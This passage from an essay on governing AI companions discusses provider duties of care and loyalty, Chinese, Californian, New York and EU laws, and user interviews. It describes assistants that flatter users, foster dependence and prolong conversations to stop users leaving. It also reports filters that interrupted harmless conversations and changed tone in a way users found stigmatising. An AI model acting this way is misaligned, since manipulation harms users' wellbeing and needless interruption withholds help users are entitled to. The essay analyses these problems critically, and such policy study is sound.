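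The duty of good faith is hard to combine with the duty of care. Suppose monitoring shows that people who use the assistant as Ruth does tend to lose touch with friends, and the company has the assistant ask about those friends. Care seems to require such a step, but good faith requires the company to justify acting on its own view of what is good for users. Lange proposes demanding a stronger justification, offering settings where possible, and letting independent reviewers examine the company's judgment about whether users have overlooked a harm or have different preferences. Settings help people who know what they want, but a user who cannot see that she is losing anything will probably choose the agreeable version. The reviewers would therefore face the same difficulty that Ifländer and colleagues raised about hidden harm.

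### From duties to product design

Lange's earlier paper, which argued that revision power wrongs users, proposes three design principles for companions. The first, commitment calibration, means a companion should not tell a user "I'll always be here for you" unless the company is willing to honor what that conveys. The second is that a provider should separate its commercial interests from its power to revise companions, through independent review of updates, mandatory notice periods and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. The third, continuity assurance, means either not implying that the companion will last or providing for its end, with help during the transition, data users can take elsewhere, and a period in which they can opt out of personality changes.

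A conventional test could check part of the first principle by counting promises of permanence in a companion's replies. The other two principles concern what the company does between conversations. Lange says that even all three only reduce the problem, because the company still holds the power.

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that companies take on fiduciary-like responsibilities when they design conversational agents to seem like human advisers. Erickson concentrates on how the assistant itself should behave. An assistant whose owner took money from payday lenders would have to disclose the payments when a user asked about small-business loans. When asked about Elon Musk, Grok could remind the user that it is unlikely to be neutral about its owner. Assistants would also ask people about their privacy preferences at the start of a conversation, admit uncertainty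 and gently challenge a user's impulses.

Erickson answers the objection that a tool cannot have duties by placing those duties on the companies that make it. Erickson answers the charge that the standard is unworkable by saying that law firms and medical practices could have made the same complaint. The worry about overbearing assistants is harder to dismiss. Erickson thinks someone who asks for the best vape should get an answer, perhaps with a warning, but where to draw the line depends on how severe and likely the harm is and whether it falls on other people.

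Disclosure gives users much of what they need when an assistant has a hidden sponsor. It helps less with an engagement target, because an assistant that disclosed that its maker profits from longer conversations would still have learned to prolong them. Lange's version goes further here, since correcting or labelling replies leaves the company's conflict of interest in place. Erickson's proposals also don't cover updates, so Ruth's company could adopt them all and still replace her assistant overnight.

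### The case against information fiduciaries

In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating digital service providers as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen published a sceptical reply in 2019. In Lange's summary, the objections are that the companies have a structural conflict of interest, that nobody could enforce the duties at such a scale, and that the fiduciary label could displace stronger measures.

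At a company that sells companionship by subscription, managers already owe duties to shareholders, who gain when users stay. A second duty, to users, would conflict with the first whenever staying was bad for the users. Lange responds by limiting the duties to extended use of AI assistants, not digital platforms in general, and by having them work through companies' internal organisation instead of individual lawsuits. Lange also presents them as a complement to regulation and competition policy.

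Narrowing the claim does not remove the conflict, which, on Lange's account of loyalty, is built into assistants that companies train on engagement. Lange concludes that a company must stop if it cannot neutralise the conflict, but a company's internal review is unlikely to order that. Lange also warns that developers might adopt the recommended procedures and claim to have complied while the conflict continues. Khan and Pozen therefore seem right that the duties would need an outside enforcer.

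Rules about updates are easier to enforce at scale than rules about replies. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that monitoring and the other usual ways of controlling human agents will work on AI systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. But people decide whether to release an update, and they do so at human speed and can record their reasons. A regulator could examine the handful of major releases a company makes in a year without reading any conversations.

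### What the laws require

China has the most detailed rules. In April 2026, five government bodies issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) gives a full translation.

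Article 8 forbids pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships, which is close to what happened to Ruth in the spring. Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn users about excessive dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries. It also forbids providers to make replacing social contact a goal of the service. When a provider finds signs of excessive dependence, it must remind the user, for example in a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. It must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. A provider may not prolong a conversation to stop someone from leaving, and many of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues collected would probably break this rule.

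Users can copy and delete their chat records, and providers must answer complaints by a stated deadline. But the measures do little about providers' power to change a companion. Providers must give notice before they end a service, or announce the closure promptly if they can't give notice in advance. If new technology significantly changes a service, they must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial regulator. So the regulator might hear about an update like the one in June without Ruth hearing about it.

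The measures can reduce users' dependence while widening the gap in knowledge, because they also give companies more information about users. Providers must collect a user's age and, where necessary, an emergency contact, and must alert that contact if the user's life appears to be in danger. This may save lives, but it requires the provider to recognise a crisis in a private conversation.

According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the highest fine under the measures is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where no other law sets a penalty. In serious cases, the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much greater threat. The measures ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, but large companies withdrew their companion apps in July, and adults lost partners the measures allowed.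 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for unclear definitions and uncertainty about which companies they regulate. That uncertainty may have made withdrawal look like the safest way to comply.

The governor approved California's law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), on 13 October 2025. Its definition of a companion chatbot comes close to the subject of relational harm. According to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting Requirements* (2025), the system must be able to meet a user's social needs, including by being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The law exempts customer-service bots. Ruth's assistant could plausibly qualify, although nobody sold it as a companion.

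The duties are narrower than the definition. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must always tell users it knows are minors. California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) describes the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in how chatbots respond to self-harm and suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's suicide prevention office on their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured because an operator breaks the law can sue. None of these provisions would have entitled Ruth to notice of an update.

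New York's law is shorter. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires an AI companion to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), in effect since 5 November 2025, requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. A separate New York State Senate bill, *An act to amend the general business law*, would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors.

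*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the two American laws with the draft of China's measures. According to the paper, American law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide what kind of relationship to have, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's approach assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to build social values into the design. The contrast is fairly accurate, but it concerns how far the state should protect users from AI companions. Neither approach gives users much protection from companies' decisions to change those companions.

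The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems in general. It bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm, and it requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* argues that lawmakers had mainly task-based systems in mind, so the Act is poorly suited to harms that build up over weeks or months. The ban would be hard to apply to an assistant that agreed with Ruth because raters liked agreement.

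| Law | Content | Design | Dependence | Power to change the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | Yes, including encouragement of self-harm | Yes, including easy exit and limits on the service's goals | Yes, directly | Slightly: notice of closure, and a safety assessment by the provider, sent to the regulator, after major technical changes |
| California | Yes, mainly replies about suicide and self-harm | Disclosure that the chatbot is artificial | Not directly | No |
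| New York | Yes, suicide and self-harm | Repeated disclosure | Not directly | No |
| EU AI Act | Not in these provisions | Disclosure, and a ban on harmful manipulation | Only if it results from banned manipulation | No |

The right-hand column is nearly empty, as it was for safety taxonomies. Laws can fit the problem better than tests because they can give users rights against a company, but these laws mostly require companies to disclose and detect more. A duty to give a month's notice before changing an AI companion's personality would be easy to write and check, though it would need an exception for urgent fixes. In April 2025, OpenAI was right to withdraw within days an update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

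Lawsuits can challenge a product's design without a new statute. Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, challenged the design of Character.AI. A court hearing such a claim could consider months of conversation, which a test of single replies does not cover. But Garcia's claim concerns a death, and a suit of this kind would not help a user whose only complaint is that the company could rewrite her AI companion.

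### When the safeguard causes the harm

Several of these laws require a system to respond when a user seems to be in trouble. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* reports interviews from November 2025 with 20 long-term companion users, some of whom described such responses as harmful. One had mentioned a feeling to ChatGPT and received a reply in a different tone, with a blue badge underneath. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," the participant said, adding that it seemed like a punishment. This person filed a disability discrimination complaint with OpenAI and had heard nothing after more than a month. Another participant said that filters had interrupted harmless conversations about female sexual health.

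This matters for any remedy that depends on detecting vulnerable users. When a problem is rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms, so a pop-up about excessive dependence could lead many people to believe wrongly that they have a problem. Reminders on a timer avoid this because everyone gets them, but they mainly repeat what users already know. Participants could describe their dependence and the system's flattery in detail, but they continued because they valued the relationship.

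How a safeguard appears also made a difference. One participant preferred the fixed legal and medical disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which did not change the tone of the conversation. New York's law allows a spoken or written notice, so a company could put the reminder that a companion is not human in a banner instead of having the companion interrupt the conversation to say so. A banner would probably be less jarring, although nobody in the interviews compared the two.

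Participants did not reject safeguards altogether. One wanted companies to intervene over suicide or paedophilia but not to "neuter the personality of the AI". Another suspected that a company had presented cost-cutting as concern for users. Lange's duty to record the real grounds for a revision is meant to expose such pretexts. Several had reported problems and were blamed or got no reply. One recalled a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested that the user had probably tried to get around the app's restrictions.

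The researchers recruited from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, so the sample leaves out most people who quit after a bad experience. Those people, and the partners and friends of users, might want stricter safeguards. Even so, the interviews suggest that users should be able to contest a safeguard. If Ruth's assistant must suggest that she talk to someone, the company could let her see what prompted the suggestion, correct it if it is mistaken, and continue the conversation in the tone she chose unless she is in immediate danger.
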